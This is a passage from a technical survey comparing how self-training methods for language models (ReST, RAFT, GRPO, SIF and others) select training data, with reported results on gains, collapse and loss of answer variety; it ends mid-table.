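ReST raises its cutoff, while the methods in this section mostly lower theirs. But the cutoffs apply to different quantities and change at different times.

| Method | What the threshold or setting controls | Direction | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReST | Score of an answer | Rises | Several times on one dataset, then resets |
| B-STaR | Score of an answer, including correctness | Falls slightly | Between rounds |
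| PLE | Margin between two answers | Falls | During training, after a batch of prompts |
| UDASA | Gap in uncertainty between two answers | Falls | Between stages on one dataset |
| APASI | Amount of error added to the worse answer | Falls | Between rounds |

As a policy improves, its scores tend to rise and its margins tend to shrink. Suppose a policy's plain answers average 0.3 and its guided ones 0.6 early in training, and 0.7 and 0.8 later. The average margin has then shrunk from 0.3 to 0.1. To keep selecting about the same share of the data, a cutoff on scores has to rise and a threshold on margins has to fall. ReST's rising cutoff and PLE's falling one can therefore serve the same purpose.

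How the policy uses the data also matters. ReST fine-tunes the policy to imitate every answer that passes the cutoff, including mediocre ones, so it makes sense to finish with the best answers. Preference training moves the policy away from the worse answer in each pair, so two similar answers can still teach it a fine distinction if the scorer ranked them correctly. This is why UDASA can end with its most ambiguous pairs, although their labels are also the most likely to be wrong.

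B-STaR comes closest to contradicting ReST, because it also applies a cutoff to individual answers and trains by supervised fine-tuning. But ReST's cutoff rises within a round, while B-STaR sets one cutoff for the whole round. A developer could combine them by starting each round with a slightly lower cutoff than the previous round started with, then raising it within the round. ReST is also meant to raise the average score, so a middling answer stops being useful once the policy can easily do better. B-STaR is meant to collect about six correct solutions per problem, and a correct solution is still useful even if its steps get a low rating. B-STaR's cutoff also moved much less than ReST's, by only 0.1 on a scale of −1 to 2.

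None of these experiments compared a rising cutoff with a falling one on the same kind of score over the same rounds. APASI's comparison of orders comes closest, but it varied the difficulty of artificial pairs. A falling cutoff that works for margins could easily do harm when applied to scores, because even a fixed cutoff on scores filters out less as the policy improves.

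## Comparisons of selection rules under equal conditions

The methods described so far use different models, prompts, scorers and training objectives, so their results can't be used to rank the selection rules. A fair test would change only the rule and keep the model, prompts and number of sampled answers the same. Few experiments do this. In one, from the appendix to ReST, three ways of setting a cutoff gave similar results. Most other evidence comes from varying one setting of a single rule, or from replacing selection with another way of training.

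### Best-of-K with more or fewer answers

RAFT applies best-of-n in every round, with n written as K. Dong and colleagues drew 2,048 prompts per round, sampled K answers to each, and trained on the highest-reward answer to each prompt. They repeated this until the reward stopped rising. The prompts came from conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, so the results concern alignment. However, Dong and colleagues used the same reward model to filter the answers and to evaluate the final models.

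The experiments started from a supervised fine-tuned LLaMA-7B model and used several values of K and several sampling temperatures. The table gives results on 4,608 held-out prompts. The last column is a rough measure of variety, calculated as the number of different two-word sequences in the answers divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

| K | Temperature | Average reward | Different two-word sequences |
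|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 0.77 | 25.0% |
| 8 | 0.7 | 2.20 | 23.0% |
| 8 | 0.85 | 2.18 | 23.7% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 2.14 | 26.3% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.25 | 23.9% |
| 32 | 0.85 | 2.33 | 24.5% |
| 32 | 1.0 | 2.29 | 25.8% |

Raising K from 8 to 32 increased the reward by 0.15 at both temperatures tested. By the usual formula for reward models, the K = 32 model would win about 54% of comparisons with the K = 8 model. Human raters compared the two on 100 prompts and preferred K = 32 on 40, K = 8 on 24 and neither on the rest. Training with K = 8 had already raised the reward by 1.4, about nine times the gain from increasing K to 32.

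Part of the reason is that best-of-K has diminishing returns. Dong and colleagues show that the best of K answers can beat the average answer by at most a constant times √(log K), so going from 8 to 32 answers raises that limit by only 29%. Training also captures only part of the gain from selection. At temperature 1.0, the best of 8 answers from the starting model had an average reward of 2.48, and the best of 32 had 3.43. Ideally, a single round would bring the policy to those levels, but after 10 to 18 rounds the trained models averaged 2.14 and 2.29, respectively. Going from 8 to 32 answers thus raised the target by 0.95 but the trained model's average by only 0.15, though the target and trained-model figures may come from different prompts.

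The sampling budgets were also unequal. The K = 32 runs needed fewer rounds but sampled roughly 2.7 times as many answers in total as the K = 8 runs, so the experiment cannot show whether K = 8 would have caught up with the same total number of answers spread over more prompts.

Temperature affected variety more than K did. Raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered the reward by 0.06 and increased the share of distinct two-word sequences from 23.0% to 26.3%. Some of that increase comes from length, since the answers at 0.7 were 10% longer and longer texts repeat more phrases. Temperature also mattered more than the cutoff in B-STaR's tests on grade-school mathematics. RAFT's optional KL penalty lowered the reward from 2.14 to 2.03 at its strongest setting and left variety almost unchanged.

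### Sampling again after each round

RAFT draws new answers from the current model in every round. Drawing them all from the first checkpoint is simpler because sampling and training happen only once. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, used best-of-32 with 2,048 prompts per round to train a 3-billion-parameter model on the same kind of conversations. They chose to iterate because they found it "far more sample-efficient" than always sampling from the first checkpoint, but they give no figures. In the ideal case, three rounds of best-of-32 would select as strongly as one round of best-of-32,768, with 96 draws per prompt instead of 32,768.

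Xiong, Dong and colleagues measured the benefit for a related method, which uses rejection sampling in the statistical sense. The method aims to sample from the policy that best balances reward against a KL penalty. If the best answer to a prompt scores one point above a typical answer and the penalty's coefficient is 0.1, sampling directly for this policy accepts only one draw in about 22,000. They therefore approach it in steps, each with a slightly weaker penalty than the last, and draw from the previous step's policy. With 11 steps, each step accepts about 40% of draws.

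In this experiment, a small reward model selected the answers and a larger one, standing in for human judgement, graded the results. DPO on the original data scored 2.15, the single-step method 2.25 and the multi-step version 2.59. On prompts from a different dataset, the gap between the single-step and multi-step versions was wider, at 1.89 against 2.41. This is better evidence than RAFT's rewards because different models selected and graded the answers. Additional training in the later rounds may account for some of the multi-step version's gain.

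More rounds can also weaken a model's other abilities. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the model became steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension as the reward rose, while its performance on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell. Stopping early preserved these abilities but resulted in a lower reward. Averaging the model's weights from before and after training generally gave a better trade-off, so a change made after training can matter as much as the number of rounds.

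### Selection against reinforcement learning

Rejection sampling fine-tuning trains only on accepted answers, whereas most reinforcement learning also lowers the probability of rejected ones. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, tested how much this difference matters on math problems. In each iteration they sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems, and a verifier scored correct answers 1 and wrong ones −1. Their version of RAFT, the rejection sampling method, keeps every correct answer instead of only the highest-scoring one, so it is a pass/fail filter.

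The simplest reinforcement learning method they tested, Reinforce, raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones. GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, first compares each answer with the others to the same problem. It replaces the reward rᵢ with

(rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

The researchers tuned each method separately. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

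| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Reinforce | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT++ uses the same filter as RAFT but corrects for the fact that, after the first of several training steps on a batch, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the answers. It weights each token (a word or part of a word) by how much more or less likely the policy now is to produce it, and limits how far that weight can push an update. The correction added 3.8 points on the Qwen model and 1.7 on the Llama model. Both gains are larger than the remaining gaps to GRPO of 0.2 and 0.8 points, so a detail of the training step can matter more than the choice between selection and reinforcement learning. Using the weights without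 the limit did worse than plain RAFT.

The study also examines which problems the model learns from. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, four sampled answers will all be wrong about 41% of the time. RAFT then has no correct answer to train on and skips the problem. The problem also has no influence under GRPO, because every reward equals the average and each answer gets a weight of zero. Reinforce instead lowers the probability of all four answers, without a better one to favour.

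Xiong, Yao and colleagues tested Reinforce after removing problems for which the model's sampled answers were all wrong or all correct. On the Llama model, dropping the all-wrong problems produced the largest rise in training reward, while dropping the all-correct ones did little. Dropping both, which they call Reinforce-Rej, raised final accuracy over Reinforce by 4.3 points on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen, enough to match GRPO. Also dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's advantage comes mainly from ignoring problems the model always gets wrong.

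One of their own results fits this conclusion poorly. They also tried subtracting the average reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and the training reward did not improve. It should have, because this subtraction also reduces the reward to zero whenever all four answers are right or all are wrong. The evidence for the separate effects consists of training curves for one model, with no repeated runs reported. The final accuracies are stronger evidence for dropping both kinds of problem than for the explanation.

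RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Which method does better can therefore depend on when training stops. RAFT++'s entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next words, had fallen much faster than GRPO's. A looser upper limit on the update weights kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results. These findings apply to problem solving with a reliable verifier. With a flawed reward model, a filter may reject better answers than it keeps, and pushing the policy away from the rejected answers could do additional harm.

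### Imitating best-of-n more closely

Using best-of-n to answer users, rather than for training, takes n times as much compute per reply. BOND trains a policy to produce answers of the same quality in a single attempt. RAFT has the same aim, but trains the policy only to imitate the best of the n answers. In the summary-writing experiment described earlier, Sessa and colleagues got higher rewards from an objective that also scores the policy's own answers than from imitation alone.

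That score is the logarithm of the answer's percentile, which Sessa and colleagues estimate by comparing the answer with 16 samples from a reference model. An answer at the 1st percentile scores −4.6, one at the 50th −0.7 and one at the 99th −0.01. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 50th therefore raises its score almost six times as much as moving one from the 50th to the 99th, so the policy mainly learns to avoid bad answers. They conjecture that the method is harder to exploit than standard reinforcement learning because of this property and because best-of-n is unaffected by the scale of the reward.

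The practical version, J-BOND, repeatedly imitates best-of-n for a small n and updates the reference model as it goes. On Google's Gemma models, it reached higher rewards than standard reinforcement learning at the same KL divergence and improved scores on several benchmarks.

*Faster WIND* (2024) identifies the limit of repeated best-of-n training as the equilibrium of a game in which two policies each maximise the logarithm of their expected win rate against the other. The paper's method, WIND, approximates this limit by training directly towards a policy that is more likely to win than lose against any other. It matched or beat J-BOND on various benchmarks with less computation for sampling and training. BOND and WIND both improve how the policy learns from a given selection rule, but their comparisons do not test one rule against another.

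### One overall score or several

The most direct comparison of filters is in *ADARUBRIC* (Ding, 2026). Its models are agents that carry out tasks in several steps, such as finding and changing information on a website. For each type of task, a language model writes roughly five criteria and grades every attempt on each from 1 to 5. The overall score is a weighted average of these grades. Ding filtered the attempts, paired better ones with worse ones, and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pairs with DPO. The table shows the trained model's success rate on WebArena, a set of web tasks. The untrained model completed 12.3% of them.

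| Filter | Attempts or pairs kept | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21.7% |
| Absolute cutoff on the overall score | 72.3% | 24.0% |
| Relative cutoff on the overall score (top 80%) | 80.0% | 23.4% |
| Separate cutoff on every criterion | 61.5% | 27.8% |
| All of these filters together | 47.2% | 26.9% |

An attempt can pass a cutoff on its overall score despite a serious failure in one part. Suppose an attempt scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning, and reasoning has a weight of 0.3. The overall score is 3.8, which passes a cutoff of 3.5 even though the reasoning failed, whereas a separate cutoff on reasoning would reject the attempt.

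Success rates with the absolute and relative cutoffs differ by only 0.6 points, or about five of WebArena's 812 tasks. The absolute cutoff was also stricter, so even that difference may not come from the type of rule. The separate cutoffs did 3.8 points better than the absolute one, but each success rate has a standard error of at least 1.5 points, and Ding reports no repeated runs. Strictness alone probably does not explain the gain, because combining all the filters was stricter still and did slightly worse. The size of the gain is uncertain because, in another of Ding's tests, the method without the separate cutoffs completed 25.2% of tasks, which would make their contribution 2.6 points.

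The experiment measured task completion after only one round of training. The same idea could suit alignment, where a helpful, fluent answer can still be dishonest and a high average score can hide the dishonesty. It would work only if the grader could detect dishonesty.

### Equal tokens and a well-tuned learning rate

Two methods trained for the same number of updates can generate very different numbers of tokens. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared standard GRPO with a version that also scores the intermediate steps of each solution by sampling many ways to finish the solution. The second version led by 1.5 percentage points after the same number of updates. But the extra samples made up 91% of the tokens it generated, and when both versions had generated the same number of tokens, it was 14.3 points behind.

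They applied the same accounting to a filter on prompts. Before each update, a small predictor estimates the model's chance of solving each of 24 mathematics problems. The filter picks the six problems with estimates closest to 50% and two at random, and the model then writes eight solutions to each. Choosing problems before generating solutions takes very little compute. With equal numbers of generated tokens, the filter raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B, averaged over 54 random seeds (repeated runs with different random choices), and by 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B over 60 seeds. Four other models showed no significant gain on the same problems. Choosing eight of the 24 problems at random did not help, so the gain came from which problems the filter chose.

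Discarding problems after the model has answered them takes more tokens. When Singh, Chen and colleagues replaced every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong, accuracy fell by 1.8 points at equal tokens. This is compatible with the gains from Reinforce-Rej, because such problems do harm under Reinforce, but GRPO already ignores them, so replacing them only uses more tokens.

The learning rate mattered about as much as the filter. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate without any filter raised accuracy by 1.9 points, which matched the filter's gain. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, at the original constant rate, the filter's lead peaked at 2.6 points early in training and shrank to 0.8 by the end. Doubling the rate for the whole run made this model worse, but when the rate started at double and fell steadily to zero, the filter's final advantage was only 0.2 points (95% interval −0.5 to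 0.9). The filter mainly helped the model improve sooner, and a better learning rate had much the same effect.

The filter here selected prompts, so the result does not apply directly to cutoffs on answers. But it does point to a weakness in the evidence for rising thresholds. ReST lowers the learning rate each time it raises the cutoff, so some of its gain could come from the lower learning rate.

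### Equal data

Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, asked whether repeated rounds help for any reason other than the data they accumulate. Qwen3-4B wrote short Lua programs and predicted what each would print. The filter kept a program if at least one of four predictions was wrong, so it selected the model's failures, whereas RAFT selects successes. Training on failures works here because the training answers come from running the programs in the Lua interpreter rather than from the model.

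The rounds added 300, 600 and 1,200 programs, and each one retrained the original model on everything collected so far. On a new test of 2,340 programs, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 8.7%, 13.8% and then 16.7%. Schröder also had the original model propose all 2,100 programs and trained it on them once. This raised accuracy to 14.6%, three quarters of the gain from three rounds. The remaining difference of 2.1 points has a 95% interval from −0.2 to 4.6, so the experiment neither establishes nor rules out a benefit from repeated rounds. The three rounds also took 825 training steps, against 525 for the single round, which could account for some of the difference.

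Two of Schröder's checks would be useful in any study of filtering. One was to measure the gains again on a new test. The project's first test contained only problems that the original model had failed when the test was made, and the first round appeared to raise the number of correct answers on it from 12 to about 90 or more out of 889. On the new test, whose problems were not selected this way, the first round gained almost nothing. The other check was to retrain models on identical data with a different random seed. One retrained model did better than its counterpart on 87 problems and worse on 57, a statistically significant difference by an ordinary test (p = 0.008). Averaged over four runs, the two groups were nearly equal, at 16.7% and 16.9%.

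### The size of each effect

The effects below come from different models and tasks, and a reward of 0.1 is not comparable to a percentage point of accuracy. Even so, changing the selection rule rarely had a larger effect than changing the learning rate or how the policy learns from the selected answers. A dash means that the paper doesn't report the number of seeds for that result.

| Change | Task | Effect | Seeds | Source |
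|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 to best-of-32 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | +0.15 reward | – | Dong and colleagues |
| Temperature 0.7 to 1.0 | Helpfulness and harmlessness | −0.06 reward | – | Dong and colleagues |
| One-step to multi-step rejection sampling | Helpfulness | +0.34 reward | – | Xiong, Dong and colleagues |
| RAFT to RAFT++ (same filter) | Mathematics | +3.8 and +1.7 points | – | Xiong, Yao and colleagues |
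| RAFT++ to GRPO | Mathematics | +0.2 and +0.8 points | – | Xiong, Yao and colleagues |
| Reinforce without all-right and all-wrong problems | Mathematics | +2.5 and +4.3 points | – | Xiong, Yao and colleagues |
| No filter to absolute cutoff | Web tasks | +2.3 points | – | Ding |
| Relative to absolute cutoff | Web tasks | +0.6 points | – | Ding |
| Absolute cutoff to separate cutoffs | Web tasks | +3.8 points | – | Ding |
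| Prompt filter, constant learning rate | Mathematics | +1.7 and +0.8 points | 54 and 60 | Singh, Chen and colleagues |
| Prompt filter, decaying learning rate | Mathematics | +0.2 points | 24 | Singh, Chen and colleagues |
| Doubled learning rate, no filter (Qwen3-0.6B) | Mathematics | +1.9 points | 24 | Singh, Chen and colleagues |
| One round to three, same amount of data | Predicting program output | +2.1 points (−0.2 to 4.6) | 4 | Schröder |

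## Long runs that measure collapse and loss of diversity

A selection rule that works well for a few rounds can still harm the model over many. Researchers call several kinds of harm "collapse", and a model can show one without the others. *Falling accuracy* means the model's typical answer gets worse. *Lost variety* means the model still answers correctly but in fewer ways. Researchers detect it by counting distinct solutions or measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Lost skills* are declines on tasks outside the training target, as when training for helpfulness made a model worse at translation.

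Almost all of the runs below train on mathematics, formal proofs or programming. They show how extended training affects problem solving, but it is an open question whether honesty or harmlessness would deteriorate in the same way.

### How a correct approach disappears

Suppose a model can solve a problem in several ways, and one approach accounts for 5% of its correct answers. If the filter keeps 10 correct answers without regard to approach, the chance that none of them uses the rare approach is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance falls to 8% if the filter keeps 50 answers, and rises to 95% with best-of-n, which keeps only one.

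If the next policy copies the mix of kept answers exactly, a lost approach never returns. An approach with only one of 10 kept answers has a 10% share, and a 35% chance of disappearing in the next round. Over many rounds, the shares change at random until only one approach remains, and the approach that started at 5% has a 95% chance of being lost by then. This happens even if the filter keeps answers from every approach at the same rate. Real models lose approaches more slowly, because an approach missing from one problem's kept answers may appear in another's, and training rarely reduces a probability to zero.

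Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove a related result for reinforcement learning. In their analysis, a correct answer earns a reward only if it turns up in a sample from the original policy. Otherwise it counts as wrong, and training lowers its probability. With 10 samples, an answer with a 20% probability turns up at least once 89% of the time, and one with a 5% probability only 40%. They call this effect *selection bias*.

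They also prove that rewarded answers gain probability in proportion to what they already had (*reinforcement bias*). If training doubles the probability of both answers, the common one rises from 20% to 40% and the rare one from 5% to 10%. The common answer is still four times as likely as the rare one, just as under exact pass/fail filtering, so in this analysis the loss of variety comes from the answers that the sample missed.

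### Higher accuracy, fewer solutions

In an early study, *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on common-sense questions, mathematics and programming. In each round the model wrote 50 answers to every problem, and the researchers used the known solutions to mark each answer as pass or fail. Accuracy generally rose for four or five rounds, then levelled off or dipped slightly. With repeated supervised fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-7B went from 41.6% to 53.9% on grade-school mathematics. Meanwhile, the models' solutions became less varied, and their performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined. Wu and colleagues call this *self-improvement reversal*.

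A developer who allows a model too few attempts per problem can miss a loss of variety. Gai and colleagues compared a model trained with GRPO to the original model, using up to 8,192 attempts per problem. The table gives the difference from the original model in percentage points. Its last row shows their own method, which gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
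|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +8.8 | +5.1 | +0.7 | −2.6 | −3.8 |
| GRPO with extra reward for unlikely correct answers | +12.7 | +8.3 | +6.8 | +4.0 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

The original model starts to solve more problems than the GRPO model only somewhere above 2,000 attempts. With that many attempts, a model can reach a short numerical answer by luck, so part of the original model's advantage may come from guessing.

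Formal proofs avoid that difficulty, because a lucky guess almost never produces a valid proof. Kruszewski and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof, and tested it on 200 others. With 16 attempts per theorem, the original model already proved as many as the GRPO model. GRPO made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but the trained model failed in 256 attempts on others that the original could sometimes solve. On one problem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

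The two studies thus differ more than a hundredfold in the number of attempts at which the loss appears. B-STaR's advantage at 32 attempts is evidence of greater variety at that scale, but only weak evidence about rarer solutions.

### Accuracy that rises and then falls

*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026) reports a much more severe failure. Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on competitive programming problems with Reinforce, and a grader passed or failed each program. In one run, accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell to nearly zero by step 200. The training problems and the grader stayed the same throughout.

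If a failed program earns a reward of zero, each step of this version of Reinforce is in effect a small round of pass/fail filtering. Exact filtering with a correct verifier cannot lower accuracy, so in that case the drop must come from the sampling or the optimiser. Lin suggests that continued training narrowed the policy around brittle patterns and reduced the variety of its solutions, but did not measure variety.

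A KL penalty did not help when Lin trained the model in three successive blocks of 50 steps. Accuracy at the end of the blocks was 6%, 75% and 22% with no penalty; 7%, 10% and 8% with a constant penalty; and 0%, 6% and 0% with a penalty that increased from block to block. Lin attributes this to measuring each block's penalty from the model at the end of the previous block, which held the policy close to a model that had already deteriorated.

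However, these accuracy figures are very noisy. All nine starting values are multiples of one sixteenth, and the model wrote 16 programs per problem, so a figure may be based on as few as one problem. The unpenalised run ended its first block at 6% and started the next at 63%, though the model was supposedly the same.

Noise also exaggerates the fall from peak to end. If a model's true accuracy stays at 20% for 20 steps and each reading averages 32 independent answers, the highest reading will exceed a typical one by about 13 points. In Lin's main experiment, which used ten blocks of 20 steps, the average drop from peak to end was 17.6 points with Reinforce and 16.5 with GRPO. Much of that drop could be chance. The fall from 81% to almost zero in the long run is harder to explain by noise, but it comes from a single run.

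The scores after ten blocks are better evidence, since Lin repeated each setting with several random seeds.

| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Final accuracy | 95% interval | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforce | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
| Reinforce with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

The early-stopping rule starts each block from the previous block's best checkpoint and stops about three steps after the point where the previous block peaked. It roughly doubled the final accuracy of Reinforce. With GRPO it helped two seeds, but the third fell from 33% to zero in the last block. The untrained model scored 25.0% on a held-out set that Lin treats as comparable, so even the best of these methods may only have limited the damage from training.

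Another of Lin's tests suggests the opposite. After five blocks of plain Reinforce, the model scored 12.3% on one held-out set of Python problems and 41.5% on another. An untrained model with 32 billion parameters scored 37.7% and 34.2% on the same sets, so they seem about equally hard. The training therefore looks destructive when measured on the first set and highly successful when measured on the second.

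Lin also claims that training for a single score caused hidden losses in other skills. The trained models solved 15% to 24% of C++ programming problems and almost none of those with instructions in languages other than English. But there is no C++ score for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, so these figures can't show that training reduced the skill.

### When confidence is the reward

The clearest collapse comes from a run with a poor scorer. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied Intuitor, a method that needs no known answers and rewards a model for being certain of each word it writes. On Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 73.4% at step 30 to zero at step 80, while average certainty rose.

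In one example, the deteriorated model had to list the divisors of 284. It calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 and checked its list repeatedly, but still left out 142. Its certainty was higher than that of an earlier checkpoint that had solved the problem.

Lu and colleagues tested whether training on fewer answers would prevent this. In three runs, they discarded 10%, 20% or 40% of the sampled answers at random. In a fourth, they kept all the answers but rewarded only the two most certain of the eight answers to each problem, a relative cutoff at the top quarter. The table shows accuracy on MATH in percent.

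| Training step | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 40% dropped | Top two of eight rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 62.2 | 60.2 |
| 20 | 73.1 | 72.8 | 67.7 | 75.9 |
| 40 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 52.6 | 65.5 |
| 60 | 15.7 | 33.8 | 39.2 | 64.7 |
| 80 | 7.1 | 15.8 | 29.5 | 21.8 |
| 115 (end) | 0.00 | 3.12 | 15.14 | 6.14 |

All three random filters peaked near 73%. Dropping more answers delayed the decline, probably because each update used less data, but it did not correct the model's bias toward certainty. The relative cutoff reached the highest peak and held up longer before it also failed. Each column is a single run, so the exact final figures mean little, but all four runs peaked and then declined.

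A small example by Lu and colleagues shows why accuracy can rise before it falls. A model gives a common wrong answer 80% of the time, the correct answer 19% of the time and a rare wrong answer 1% of the time. The score ranks the rare wrong answer highest, the correct one next and the common wrong one last. Training first shifts the model from the common wrong answer to the correct one, and accuracy climbs to 52%. It then shifts the model to the rare wrong answer, and accuracy falls towards zero. The score's ranking stays the same throughout, but following it improves accuracy only while the common wrong answer is the main alternative to the correct one.

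### Did selective feedback hold?

Lu and colleagues' own method, SIF, still relies on the model's certainty but requires more consistent evidence. It sorts the certainty values of an answer's words from highest to lowest and averages them in ten windows. One answer beats another only if its average is higher in at least eight windows. SIF rewards an answer if it beats at least three quarters of the others to the same problem. It ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips problems where every remaining answer gets the same reward.

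SIF remained stable for the 115 steps tested, which made up one pass through the training problems. In the main comparison of filters, it peaked at 73.4% and finished at 72.7%. A random filter that discarded the same share of answers at every step fell from 67.6% to 61.8%, and a filter based only on length fell from 69.2% to 65.2%. Unfiltered Intuitor finished at 62.7% in this comparison but had fallen to zero in the other run, and the paper does not explain the difference.

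It is less clear which part of SIF prevents collapse. The answers it kept were only two to five points more accurate than the full set, so the filter alone is weak. The researchers also tested a version without windows or a minimum length, which rewarded an answer if its average certainty beat that of three quarters of the others. With eight answers, that means rewarding the top two, the same rule that ended at 6.14% accuracy in the longer run. This version scored almost as well as full SIF, but the test lasted only 40 steps. The top-two rule still had 65.5% accuracy at step 40 of the longer run, so the test may have been too short to show a collapse.

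SIF's final models averaged 1.5, 15.2 and 6.1 points above the three starting models on 12 mathematics and science tests. Although Qwen3-1.7B's average rose, its score on grade-school problems fell from 88.1% to 83.6%, while its score on a set of harder MATH problems rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. GRPO with known answers left the grade-school score unchanged, which suggests that the certainty reward caused the drop.

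SIF's effect on the variety of answers is harder to judge. In separate 80-step runs, it raised both pass@8 and single-answer accuracy on all seven tests for both models, but eight attempts per problem are too few to detect the losses that GRPO caused in the other studies.

### How good a verifier must be

SIF improves a weak signal from within the model. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how accurate an outside check has to be. In their theory, a model labels examples with one of two labels and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier keeps each correct label with probability φ and each wrong one with probability ψ. A new model then trains on what remains. With unlimited data, it learns the task perfectly if p is below

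p\* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and learns the exact opposite if p is above it.

The condition means that more than half of the kept labels must be correct. Suppose 600 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct labels and 45% of the wrong ones passes 360 correct and 270 wrong, so training succeeds. If it keeps 70% of the wrong ones, it passes 420 of them and training fails. With no verifier, training fails whenever more than 50% of the labels are wrong.

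The verifier can therefore make many mistakes, as long as it keeps correct labels at a sufficiently higher rate than wrong ones. A stricter cutoff helps only if it lowers the ratio ψ/φ. A cutoff that keeps a tenth as many correct labels and a tenth as many wrong ones has the same breakdown point but leaves less data.

The sudden switch between perfect success and total failure depends on having only two labels and unlimited data. A language model can be wrong in many ways, and scattered errors may do less harm than a majority of answers that share the same error. But if the verifier always passes the same kind of mistake, the model can learn that mistake even when most of the kept answers are right.

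In one of two experiments that support the general idea, a small model predicted numerical properties of matrices. Its first choice was within 1% of the correct value for 20.2% of matrices, while at least one of its 50 candidates was that close for 60.4%. Choosing the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability gave only 19.2%, so the model's confidence could not be used to identify the good answers, which is the weakness seen with Intuitor.

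The other experiment used news summaries written by Llama-2. Training on unfiltered summaries produced a worse model than the one that wrote them, even with more data, while training on imperfectly filtered summaries produced a better one. Llama-3 is more capable than Llama-2, but using it as the filter gave worse results than letting Llama-2 select from its own summaries. Feng and colleagues found that an estimate of p\* predicted the results well, so a developer could use it to compare verifiers before training.

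Their theory covers one round of filtering and retraining. In the later theory of repeated retraining with a verifier, the model converges to whatever the verifier treats as true, and small systematic errors matter more in long runs. Both theories concern accuracy, but even a verifier that recognises every correct answer can leave too few examples of a rare approach.

### Remedies for lost variety

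*Rewarding neglected solutions.* Kruszewski and colleagues compare the policy with the original model after removing its wrong answers. For each correct answer, let p be its probability in that filtered model and π its probability in the current policy. The reward is

(p/π)^(1−α) − 1,

with an upper limit of 10. Wrong answers get −1. The setting α determines how much neglect matters. With α at 0.25, a correct answer that the policy produces a quarter as often as it should gets +1.8, and one that it produces four times too often gets −0.65, almost as bad as a wrong answer. With α at 0.999, every correct answer gets about zero, so the reward is practically pass/fail.

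In the Lean experiments, a setting of 0.25 performed best with 256 attempts and made only three previously solvable problems unsolvable. It also raised single-attempt accuracy considerably, though less than GRPO did. A strong KL penalty preserved the model's ability to solve hard problems about as well. This differs from Lin's result, and a likely reason is that the penalty here always measured divergence from the original model.

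The extra reward that Gai and colleagues give to unlikely correct answers works in a similar way. On five mathematics benchmarks it beat ordinary GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points with one attempt and by 0.5 to 6.7 points with 64. In the comparison with the original model, however, it was slightly behind GRPO at 16, 64 and 128 attempts. Their proof that the method beats a general bonus for variety is inconclusive, because its inequality for diversity, as printed, is reversed under the paper's own definition.

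Rewarding variety did not always help in these experiments. A general bonus for varied output lowered pass@8 by 9.0% on logic puzzles with 1.5 solutions on average, and raised it by 3.4% on number puzzles with 15.7. Variety may help more with requests for advice or writing, which usually have many acceptable answers, but the experiments did not include any.

A filter can keep a rare approach only if the model produces it. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, had Qwen3-4B propose several approaches to a programming problem before writing any solutions. In one version it listed the approaches, and in another it built a tree of decisions and followed different branches. The model then wrote a full solution for each approach, and the researchers trained it on these solutions with the proposed approaches removed from the prompt.

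They used only problems that the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts. The table shows the percentage of similarly hard problems that the trained models solved, averaged over two benchmarks not used in training.

| Training data | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| Correct answers from 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2 | 1.1 | 5.2 |
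| Correct answers from 64 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2 | 1.8 | 6.5 |
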